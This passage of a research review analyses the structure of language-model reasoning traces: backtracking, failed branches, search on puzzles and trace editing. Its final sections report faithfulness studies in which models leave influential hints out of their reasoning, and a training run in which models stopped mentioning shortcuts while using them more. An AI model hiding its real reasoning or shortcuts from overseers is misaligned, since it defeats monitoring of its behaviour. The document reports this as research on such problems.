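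Jiang and colleagues found well-organised traces with wrong answers, where the model might have misread the question or miscalculated, and poorly organised traces with right answers, where it might have guessed or tried every possibility. They expect structure to become less useful for finding errors as models learn to write more coherent traces.

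## Sequential and branching search on puzzles whose steps can be checked

Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decide which steps had failed, and Banfi and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to decide which were redundant. On a puzzle with exact rules, a program can make many of these decisions. In Sudoku, for example, it can check whether a digit breaks a rule, whether it is the right digit, and whether the grid can still be completed. A language model may still be needed to translate the trace into moves, but not to judge them.

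Checking whether a solution is still reachable is especially useful for studying in-trace branches. The failed-step fraction (FSF) counts every abandoned attempt, but a program can distinguish hopeless attempts from those that would have worked. Puzzles also allow controlled experiments because a program can write the training traces. Researchers can train two models on the same problems with differently structured reasoning and see which solves more.

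### How errors build up and how recovery changes the result

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and each has a 98% chance of being right, regardless of what happened before. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. For 100 steps, it is about 13%.

This calculation predicts the accuracy of the answer only if a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They treat a chain as correct only if every step is correct, and they assume that an error carries into every later step. On this basis, they trained a model to locate errors using only labels for whether each final answer was right. On maths solutions in which people had marked the first error, the model's average F1 score was 40.2%, against 38.1% for the next best method on the same base model.

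Now suppose the model checks each step as it goes, catches a fraction d of the wrong ones, and redoes those. Each retry also has a 98% chance of being right.

```
chance that a step is right when the model moves on
    = 0.98 / (1 - 0.02 x d)

d = 0      20 steps all right: 67%
d = 1/3                        76%
d = 1/2                        82%
d = 0.9                        96%
```

This assumes that the model never rejects a right step. If it rejects right and wrong steps equally often, accuracy stays at 67% and the trace gets longer. Backtracking therefore helps only to the extent that the model rejects wrong steps more often than right ones.

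The same arithmetic explains how backtracking can help a model even though traces with more dead ends are more often wrong. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong when its attempt at a question starts well and 5% when it starts badly, and it catches 90% of its errors in both cases.

| Steps that go wrong | Average dead ends per attempt | Right without backtracking | Right with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
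| 1% | 0.18 | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.94 | 36% | 90% |

Feng and colleagues found that attempts with more dead ends are less accurate. Still, being able to backtrack helps every attempt. Forbidding backtracking would eliminate the dead ends, but it would also eliminate most of the accuracy on the harder attempts.

The weakest-link assumption fails on traces like these if it is applied strictly. In the garden problem, the guess that the sides are 1 and 91 would make the whole trace count as incorrect, although the answer is right. Jia and colleagues sketch an extension from chains to graphs. Each node is a premise or conclusion, and backtracking deletes the nodes that the model has retracted. Only the remaining derivation has to be free of errors. For the garden problem, that leaves steps 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, which are all correct.

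The extension fits what *ReasoningFlow* found, that most erroneous steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces don't contribute to the answer. But Jia and colleagues did not test the extension, and it would need a way to identify which statements a model has retracted. Even retracted text can influence what the model writes next.

### One long chain against many short ones

Recovering from an error takes extra tokens, since the model has to make the error, notice it and go back. A developer could use the same number of tokens for several short attempts instead. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove that for some problems no reasonable number of short attempts can replace a long one.

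The problem uses two separate networks of points connected by lines. The model receives the lines in random order, along with a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination is connected to the starting point, so a random guess is right half the time.

One of their theorems shows that, as maps get larger, a majority vote over attempts of a fixed length does hardly better than guessing, even if the number of attempts grows as any fixed power of the map's size. A single attempt can solve the problem if its length grows with the map. The proof covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. It depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture that certain shallow circuits can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory.

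Another theorem covers longer attempts, on networks that are each a row of junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and the solver can't tell which is shorter without following them. A solver that chooses at random will travel 1.5 times the length of the shortest route on average, and it becomes very unlikely to do much better as the number of junctions grows.

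Under the theorem, the accuracy gap between a larger and a smaller budget widens quickly as the number of junctions grows. With 100 junctions, a budget of 2.4 times the shortest route gives at least 86% accuracy, while a budget of 1.2 times gives at most 55%. With 400 junctions, the larger budget gives more than 99.9% and the smaller one at most 50.0006%. At that size, a majority vote would need more than a billion attempts with the smaller budget to be right two thirds of the time.

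This second theorem assumes that each piece of reasoning can only look up the neighbours of one point, and that the solver can only move outwards from points it has already found. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to think that language models are limited in roughly this way, but have not proved it.

Their experiments support the assumption. They trained small transformers on maps with dead ends and up to five sections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from direct but not always shortest routes, and one from full records of a depth-first search, which follows a path until it ends and then returns to the last untried turn. On the largest maps, the model trained on searches always found a valid route. The model trained on direct routes found one 11% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes almost never did.

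The shortest-route model succeeded about as often as a solver picking turnings at random would take the shortest route. On the largest maps, that is once in 768 tries, so a developer would need about 1,770 samples for a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller map. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped only beyond that point.

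The successful model wrote one long trace full of dead ends, while the models that had learned only straight routes failed, so this result doesn't favour straight traces over branching ones.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same trend with reinforcement learning. They took a model that had learned direct routes on three-section maps and repeatedly retrained it on its own successful attempts. Over four rounds, its rate of valid routes rose from 21% to 92% and its traces grew longer. Some of the successful attempts included backtracking, although the original training data had none.

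Mirtaheri and colleagues note that lengthening chains brings diminishing returns, and suggest that parallel sampling becomes more efficient once the chains are long enough for the problem.

### CountDown and Sudoku at equal compute

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) used CountDown and Sudoku puzzles to compare a model that backtracks within one trace with a model that makes many short attempts. Both models got the same amount of computation. In the paper's version of CountDown, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 - 25 + 3) x 4. The Sudoku puzzles were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

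Two small models were trained from scratch for each puzzle. The backtracking model learned from records of a depth-first search, including every wrong turn. The direct model learned from the same records with the wrong turns removed. At test time, the direct model made many attempts at each problem and was scored as correct if any attempt was right.

Sets of traces that take the same computation can contain different numbers of tokens, because each new token is computed from all the earlier ones and so takes more computation as the trace gets longer. By the team's formula for their 17-million-parameter model, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes as much computation as about 11 traces of 512 tokens, though it is only eight times as long as one of them.

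The direct model did better than the backtracking model on CountDown at every budget, but worse on Sudoku. The better way to search therefore differed between the two puzzles, even though they are equally well structured by most of the usual criteria, with exact rules and answers that a program can check.

One reason is the quality of the searches used for training. The search program solved only 57% of the CountDown problems, and the backtracking model learned to search the same way, making more mistakes on the problems where the program did. With its full budget, the backtracking model solved 102 of the 200 test problems, and making it larger didn't help. The direct model wasn't trained on the program's mistaken steps, and it found more efficient solutions of its own. On Sudoku, the search program solved about 98% of the puzzles, so the backtracking model could still learn a lot from its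 searches.

The backtracking model also wrote out more than it needed to. When Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each search from the training traces, so that the model had to do that step without writing it out, the number of solved problems rose from 102 to 124, making it roughly as good as the direct model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but less.

Qin and colleagues argue that depth matters too. A CountDown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku takes 50 to 60 entries. To test this, they made CountDown deeper by joining two problems. The player uses four numbers to reach a stated halfway number, then four more to reach the final target. The direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which narrowed the backtracking model's lead at the larger of two model sizes.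 The result at the smaller size was unclear.

Error accumulation may explain why depth would have this effect. Suppose a direct model solves a single CountDown problem in 30% of its attempts, so it needs seven attempts for at least a 90% chance of one success. If it has to solve two such problems in a row, only 9% of attempts succeed, and it needs 25 attempts, each twice as long, for the same chance. Once a model that backtracks has reached the halfway number, it can keep the first half of its solution and search only for the second.

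The result on the deeper CountDown is fairly good evidence for the depth explanation because the other explanation predicts a different result. The search program presumably solved fewer of the joined problems than of the single ones, and a worse teacher should have widened the direct model's lead. But each comparison uses 200 test problems, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

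The direct model's success on CountDown also depends on having a perfect checker to pick out the right attempt. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common answer instead, accuracy was about the same as for a single attempt, partly because many CountDown problems have several correct solutions, which split the vote. Parallel sampling may therefore be much less useful on problems where nobody can check the answer.

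### Training on failed branches

A model trained only on correct solutions has little chance to learn what to do after a mistake. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters, using a task in which mistakes are almost unavoidable. The model must find a path through a hidden network from a start to a goal. It sees only the moves available from its current position, so a move that looks fine can lead to a dead end several moves later.

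They fine-tuned two copies of the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 on 300 of these problems. One copy learned only from correct paths. For the other, they also had the model explore, used a program to find where its attempts failed, and trained it to return to the point where each attempt had gone wrong.

| Training | Problems solved | Average actions | Average backtracks | Backtracks to the exact wrong choice |
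|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 29.9 | 0.0 | None |
| Correct paths only | 3.8% | 24.2 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Correct paths and failed branches | 76.5% | 11.0 | 2.1 | 48% |

The model that learned from failures wrote less than half as much, although it backtracked more than four times as often. A count of backtracks would not have shown this difference in quality. Returning to a useful place and then doing something different seems to be what matters.

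This result doesn't contradict Qin and colleagues' finding that correct solutions made better training data for CountDown. Qin and colleagues gave their direct model many attempts at each problem, while Beresnev and colleagues gave each model one. If every hidden-network problem had the same 3.8% chance of success on each attempt, the model trained on correct paths would need about 37 attempts to match the other model's 76.5%, and would take roughly 80 times as many actions. The puzzles also differ in that a CountDown player can see all four numbers from the start, while even a skilled solver of the hidden network can't recognize a dead end in advance.

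The gains were smaller on puzzles where the model could see the whole problem. On four-by-four Sudoku, training with failed branches raised accuracy from 65% to 82% on mixed puzzles and from 48% to 66% on the hardest ones. On Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, accuracy rose from 29% to 50%.

Not all of this improvement came from recovery. Across three runs, the new model solved nearly 700 Blocksworld tasks that the other model didn't, but Beresnev and colleagues report that backtracking helped in only a little over 11% of them. Exploration also gave the model more examples of successful moves, which may account for much of the rest. On Sudoku, tripling the training on failed branches improved the model's backtracks but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved, so a model can learn where to backtrack to without learning which move to make next.

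Much as Jia and colleagues propose, the software in these experiments removes an abandoned branch from the text the model reads when the model backtracks. Removing the branch completely made the model likely to repeat the same mistake, so the team had the software leave a short note about what failed. On Sudoku, models with these notes solved more puzzles than models without them. A failed branch can therefore contain useful information, even though none of its steps belongs in the final solution.

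### Behaviours that reinforcement learning can build on

Beresnev and colleagues taught recovery directly. Developers of reasoning models more often reward correct answers and let the model find its own methods. This works only if the model sometimes tries a useful method without being taught it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were initially poor at CountDown. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

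They looked for four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training began. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout training.

This could have been a coincidence, since the two models differ in many ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama briefly on traces, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning as before, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Two comparisons help explain why:

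- Traces filled with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone didn't help.
- Traces with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as traces with right answers.

The second comparison is strong evidence that structure can matter separately from content. But the structure affects what the model can learn, which doesn't imply that a trace with more backtracking is more likely to be right. A behaviour that rarely helps in any one attempt can still be valuable in training if successful attempts include it, because training then makes it more common.

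In a model that had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal-setting and working backwards. This may be because CountDown has few possible solutions, and each is quick to test. A task with longer solutions might reward subgoals more.

Qin and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they applied reinforcement learning to their CountDown models. The backtracking model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70% of the problems at the largest, more than the search program it had originally copied. The direct model became much better at solving problems on the first try, succeeding just over 40% of the time. But its attempts also became more alike, so making many of them helped less. The training method therefore affects which structure looks better on CountDown.

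### Tree shapes on three kinds of puzzle

Researchers had trained the models in those experiments to search in a particular way. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an existing reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, searches without such training. Another language model translates each sentence of the trace into an operation, such as deriving a fact, making an assumption or closing off a branch. A program then builds the tree from these operations, checking at each step whether the new step follows from what came before and whether a correct solution is still reachable.

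The three tasks were ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles about who lives in which house; the 24 Game, which is CountDown with a target of 24; and PlanBench, which requires a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks.

| Task | Typical tree | Typical failure | Correct | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | One deep chain, split at a few assumptions | Derives the same facts again until the budget runs out | 70.2% | 27.0% |
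| 24 Game | Shallow fan of alternatives from the same start | Gives an answer that depends on an impossible step | 78.0% | 7.0% |
| PlanBench | Chain of actions that rarely branches | Includes impossible actions that pass the model's own checks | 25.6% | 0.6% |

The shallow fan on the 24 Game resembles parallel sampling, except that the model writes its attempts one after another in the same trace. This fits Qin and colleagues' result. When a puzzle takes only three operations, an abandoned attempt contains little worth keeping, so separate short attempts lose almost nothing and use less compute. On ZebraLogic, each fact the model establishes helps it work out the next, and a new attempt would have to establish them all again.

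Li, Wang and colleagues also measured which kinds of step are associated with wrong answers. The middle column below compares the odds of a wrong answer in traces with and without each kind of step, for the same task and length. A value of 1 means no difference. The last column gives the typical share of the trace that the model spends on the consequences of the step, such as the search between leaving a good branch and returning to it.

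| Event | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Derives something that the established facts don't allow | 2.90 | 2.6% |
| Abandons a branch that could still succeed | 1.07 | 20.8% |
| Rejects a good branch for a false reason | 0.87 | 37.5% |
| Derives a known result again | 0.98 | 0.3% |

Leaving a good branch wastes a lot of text but has little association with a wrong answer, because the model usually reaches the right answer another way. Invalid steps take up little text but are much more strongly associated with a wrong answer. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the invalid steps on each task. In the 20-step example, catching a third of the errors raises accuracy only from 67% to 76%.

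These results suggest that FSF mixes events with very different consequences. Words that signal a change of direction, such as "alternatively", are also ambiguous. In half of the steps that a detector based on these words flagged as giving up too soon, the model was leaving a branch that could no longer succeed. Discouraging a model from using these words would suppress good decisions about as often as bad ones.

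The odds ratios compare traces of the same length, but abandoning good branches makes traces longer, so they may understate the harm. They also don't control for differences between questions, although the team had three attempts at each one. The method still depends on interpreting the text correctly. Expert reviewers confirmed 78% of the steps it flagged as invalid, but only 32% of those it flagged as giving up on a good line of reasoning.

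### How concentrated the reasoning is

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a trace's logic leads towards the solution. It introduces a benchmark of 21 grid puzzles and analyses graphs of claims from traces on one of them, Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees. GPT-5.2 extracts the claims, and GPT-5-mini identifies which earlier claims each one depends on. A program then checks whether each claim is true.

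Their measure, reasoning flow efficiency, treats the graph like a set of pipes. Equal amounts of water enter at every claim that has no premises. The water at each claim divides equally among the claims that depend on it, until it reaches the end. The measure is based on how evenly the water has spread.

```
efficiency = (ln V - H) / (ln V - ln S)

V = number of claims in the graph
S = smallest number of claims that state the solution
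H = entropy of the flow (higher when it is more spread out)
```

Suppose a graph has 100 claims and stating the solution takes 10 claims. If the flow spreads evenly over all 100, H is ln 100 and efficiency is 0. If it spreads evenly over 10, efficiency is 1. If it spreads evenly over 40, efficiency is about 0.40.

Efficiency has almost no correlation with the number of tokens (-0.05), so long traces are not necessarily less focused than short ones. Longer traces mainly contain more checking relative to the work that supports the solution. Efficiency correlates with accuracy at 0.37, but accuracy here means the share of claims that are true, and the main analysis covers only puzzles that the model solved. In one example, the same model produced a focused trace and a wandering one on the same puzzle, and both reached the right answer.

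Simpler measures predict the share of true claims better. That share has a correlation of -0.67 with the number of claims and -0.62 with the graph's width. Berdoz and colleagues argue that these measures mostly reflect how hard the puzzle is, whereas efficiency adjusts for the size of the graph. That is plausible, but adjusting for size doesn't fully adjust for difficulty. Failed attempts at Tents were less than half as efficient as successful ones, perhaps because the failures were on harder puzzles.

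The links between claims are also less certain than the claims themselves. A program can check whether a claim about the grid is true, but working out why the model made it requires interpretation. When the researchers inspected 200 links by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, with a single missing premise counted as an error.

### Comparing structures across problem types

If the traces for each kind of puzzle have their own typical shape, pooling puzzles can mislead in the same way as pooling easy and hard questions. Suppose every 24 Game trace branches, no PlanBench trace does, and branching makes no difference within either task. Qwen3-8B's actual success rates are about 78% on the 24 Game and 26% on PlanBench, so branching would still appear to triple the chance of success in the pooled data.

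Sorting problems by type before comparing them, as Li, Kargupta and colleagues do with their 28 elements, reduces this difficulty only if problems of the same type call for the same kind of search. CountDown and Sudoku are both well-structured puzzles, but they call for different kinds of search. The depth of the solution seems to matter, as do whether mistakes are visible in advance and whether the solver can confirm partial results. Researchers could record these properties for each problem and test whether they predict which trace structures succeed. These properties might explain more than how well structured the problem is.

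Measures that account for a problem's demands should also be easier to compare across puzzles than raw counts. Five backtracks may be excessive on a puzzle with three moves but reasonable on one with fifty. The share of backtracks that return to the wrong choice means much the same on both, as does the share of abandoned branches that could still have succeeded. Reasoning flow efficiency adjusts for solution length, but Berdoz and colleagues have so far demonstrated it on only one puzzle.

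None of these measures transfers easily to ill-structured problems. Li, Wang and colleagues limit their method to tasks with checkable answers and a finite set of possibilities, because the program has to work out whether a branch can still succeed. No program can work out whether an abandoned argument about redistributing wealth would have led to a good answer, so for such questions researchers have to ask a person or another language model which branches were worth keeping.

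## Editing traces and selecting among them

Wrong answers tend to come with more abandoned work, but this correlation can't show whether the abandoned work causes the errors. To test this, Feng and colleagues used the failed-step fraction (FSF) to choose among finished traces. They also cut failed branches out of traces and had the model continue from the edited traces.

### Choosing the trace with the fewest failed steps

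The first test used 64 traces per problem from each model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond. It compared four ways of choosing one trace per problem: the lowest FSF, the shortest length, the lowest review ratio (the highest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), or at random. Choosing by FSF was more accurate than choosing at random for every model on both sets of questions, by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points on AIME. Choosing by length or review ratio generally helped less.

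On 30 problems, a gain of 5 to 13 points is about 1.5 to 4 problems. The error bars come from redrawing the 64 traces for the same problems, so they don't show how much the gain would vary on another year's exam. Claude labelled the failed steps and was the weakest of the models on AIME, so it probably wasn't just spotting the stronger models' wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues repeated the test on 180 of the harder competition questions. The results were similar for Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1, but for Qwen, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review gave an accuracy of zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen these questions in training. That explanation seems odd, because a model that remembers an answer should write short, correct traces. A fault in generating or scoring the shortest traces would better explain the zero accuracy.

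They call this test causal because they hold the candidate traces fixed and change only the selection rule. The test shows that the rule affects the accuracy of the selected answers, but it can't show that dead ends affect the accuracy of a trace. In the earlier example, half of a model's attempts have a helpful setup, which leads to fewer dead ends and 80% accuracy, while the other half are 30% accurate. Choosing at random gives 55% accuracy. The trace with the lowest FSF among 64 will almost always have the helpful setup, so choosing it raises accuracy to about 80%, even though the dead ends in this example do no harm.

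### Cutting out failed branches

The second test does change the traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B. Claude identified where each failed branch began and quoted the first 20 words of every step, so that a program could find the place in the text. The team then prepared three beginnings for the model to continue from:

- the trace up to the end of the failed branch;
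- the trace up to the start of the failed branch;
- the trace up to the start of the failed branch, plus a short summary of the branch.

They did this for the first and last failed branches in each trace. The model wrote eight continuations from each beginning, 11,520 in all. The table shows how many reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | With the branch | Without it | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
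| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing a failed branch from the trace raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias later reasoning even after the model backtracks.

### The effect of editing only failures

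The first two columns compare each attempt just after the failed branch and just before it. All the attempts ended in a wrong answer, so each one's chance of success must have fallen to zero at some point. On average, the chance will therefore be lower after the branch than before it, even if failed branches do no harm overall.

Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success before a branch. The branch is equally likely to raise that chance to 60%, perhaps by ruling out a tempting mistake, or to lower it to 20%. The average chance after the branch is still 40%.

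| Chance after the branch | Attempts | End right | End wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Average 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a researcher collects only the 60 wrong attempts. After the branch, 20 of them had a 60% chance of reaching the right answer and 40 had a 20% chance, for an average of 33%. Cutting the branch returns the chance to 40% for all of them, an apparent gain of 7 points. The average chance after the branch is 50% among the 40 right attempts, so the same cut would lower it by 10 points.

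The branches in this example affect individual attempts, and cutting them would help the attempts they set back. The same is true of the traces Feng and colleagues edited, because the model wrote new continuations from each beginning. But their result doesn't imply that failed branches are harmful in general. A developer who doesn't know in advance which attempts will fail would also cut the helpful branches, and in this example would gain nothing.

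How much of the observed gain this could explain depends on how much a branch changes the chance of success. If branches are neutral on average and every attempt starts with the same chance, the gain is:

```
gain from cutting = variance of the chance after the branch
                    / (1 - chance before the branch)

in the example:     0.2^2 / (1 - 0.4) = 0.067
```

For GPT-oss at the first branch, an even split between chances of 59% and 13% would produce the whole gain. For DeepSeek-R1 at the last branch, the swings would have to be much larger. For instance, about a third of the branches might raise the chance from 24% to 69% while the rest lowered it to zero. Abandoned attempts seem unlikely to help that much that often. But smaller swings would be enough if the starting chances varied widely, because an attempt that fails on a question the model usually solves must have started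 with a high chance and then lost it. Selection could therefore explain much of the gain, and the published averages don't rule out that it explains all of it.

One pattern in the table supports Feng and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1's chance of a correct answer is 20.9% after the first failed branch and 23.8% before the last, so it seems to fall during failed branches rather than between them. GPT-oss shows a similar pattern, with 28.1% and 27.3%. However, traces with only one failed branch count towards both figures, and they alone would produce some of this pattern.

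### What the summaries add

The summaries help separate the effect of a branch's text from the effect of what the model learned in it. A summary records what the model tried and that it failed, but omits the full working. For DeepSeek-R1, the summary recovers more than 80% of the gain from removing the branch. If the chance of a correct answer fell only because the attempt had run into a real difficulty, a summary of that difficulty should leave the chance about as low. The recovery therefore suggests that the text itself causes some of the drop.

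The selection problem may still affect this comparison, though less so. Choosing failed attempts favours those where the full text happened to mislead the model, and a rewritten version may not mislead it in the same way. A summary may also show what went wrong more clearly than the original.

For GPT-oss at the first branch, the summary raises accuracy by less than 1.5 points, which is little more than the uncertainty in the two figures. Feng and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps early branches mislead the model mainly through their conclusions. If the model rejects a good method for a bad reason, a summary will repeat the rejection, while removing the branch lets the model try the method again. Li, Wang and colleagues found such mistaken rejections in Qwen3-8B's puzzle traces. Reading the GPT-oss summaries would show whether they rule out methods that could have worked.

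### Which control would settle it

The most useful control would be to make the same cuts in a random sample of attempts, including those that ended in right answers. Removing the failed branches would raise accuracy over the whole sample if they are harmful on average, and leave it unchanged if they have no effect on average. Replacing some branches with neutral text of the same length would then show whether their content matters or just their length.

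Researchers can also insert errors themselves, so that the choice of errors doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) starts a trace with an unhelpful thought, lets the model continue, and compares the model's accuracy with and without the inserted thought. A model may find an inserted thought easier or harder to dismiss than one it wrote itself, so this method complements the first control but doesn't replace it.

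*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) plants errors at set rates in the record of a model's earlier turns on a long task. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. The exception was Qwen3's thinking models, whose accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed about the same whatever the error rate. This exception is some evidence against Feng and colleagues' explanation, although a mistake in an earlier turn may have less influence than one in the trace the model is still writing.

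Even if failed branches do some harm, cutting text has drawbacks. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that methods for shortening traces assume certain steps are useless instead of checking each one. They cite a study by Zhen and colleagues (2025) in which removing redundant text from before the answer lowered accuracy. Cutting is riskier still for an agent that acts on the world. If it deletes the wrong file and software then removes the record of this, the file is still missing but nothing in the agent's history explains why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tests cases where the record and the world disagree in this way, and finds that cleaning the record does harm.

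### Whether answers depend on the written steps

The structure of a trace can affect the answer only if the model uses what it has written. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model that predates today's reasoning models. In one experiment, the researchers cut the model's traces short and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model write the rest. The last two columns show how often each edit changed the answer, averaged over the edit's position in the trace.

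| Multiple-choice test | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with one | Changed by cutting short | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its traces for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, editing the trace often changed the answer, but writing a trace barely improved accuracy, so a model can rely on a trace without benefiting much from it. Replacing the trace with a similar length of dots didn't help on any of the eight tests, so the benefit on algebra came from what the model wrote, not from the extra computation. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks.

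These traces averaged four sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens. Feng and colleagues' edits are better evidence for those models. Adding or removing a branch changed how often the model went on to reach the right answer, though this result may not apply to failed branches in general.

### Right answers after wrong steps

A trace can contain an invalid step and still end in the right answer. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time and planting a mistake in its trace changed only 7% of its answers, so most of the traces with mistakes must have ended in the right answer.

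*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can continue after a corrupted step. In one example, a false claim that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy replaces a correct statement about mitochondria. The model might ignore the claim and continue with mitochondria, correct it explicitly, or accept it and choose the wrong answer. The first two end in the right answer, but only the second leaves any sign in the trace that the model detected the error.

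When a model openly corrects an error, it adds a review step and perhaps a failed branch, so the trace can have a higher FSF than one in which the model ignores the error or builds on it. In such cases, a developer who selects the trace with the lowest FSF would favour uncorrected mistakes. The correlations suggest that this isn't usual, but it may be one reason FSF is an imperfect guide.

Comparing several traces can help identify invalid steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) combines candidate traces into one graph and keeps only the steps that many of them share. This should remove occasional mistakes, but it would keep any that the model makes consistently.

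### Causes that a trace leaves out

Even when an answer depends on the trace, it may also depend on something the trace doesn't mention. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the best-known results, from Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

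Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. In related work on the same 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, Young classified the traces in three ways and found that the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

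Most benchmark questions contain no hints, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary traces omit something important. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on normal questions instead. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Thinking models did better than others on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

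Training can widen the gap between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it does. In a small Google training run that put pressure on the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% while signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%. These figures come from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the model discussed in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

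Such training could also make structure less useful for predicting correctness. Models trained to write traces with few failed steps may stop writing their failures down, and FSF would then no longer predict whether the answer is right.

### Which steps matter

Several studies from 2026 try to measure the effect of individual steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, have the model write 50 new continuations from each point in a trace and record how often they reach the original answer. A step's advantage is the change in that rate when the step is added. In one geometry trace, a general check for errors did not change the rate, while a later check of one point's coordinates found a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%. Both steps begin with "Alternatively, maybe", and a method that counts types of step would treat them alike.

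Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the rate by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, which used mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. The share was even lower with thinking mode on. In correct answers with thinking mode off, steps that checked the work or dealt with uncertainty were the most likely to be consequential. A few checks may therefore be very valuable, even though traces with more review are usually less accurate.

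They also asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best of these judges scored far below the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a judge for the task helped considerably on wrong answers but much less on right ones. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly finds that the text is a poor guide to which steps a trace doesn't need. The model's internal activity is a better guide, and it distinguishes important steps even before the model has written what follows. Graphs that a language model builds from the text may therefore miss much of what determines the answer.

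With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but this doesn't follow, because each continuation includes all the reasoning the model still has to write. Similarly, someone who can reliably do long division on paper is likely to succeed from the start, but still needs the paper to work through the steps. Du and colleagues recognise elsewhere that a step can be logically necessary and have no advantage, so a low advantage doesn't mean the model could skip the step.

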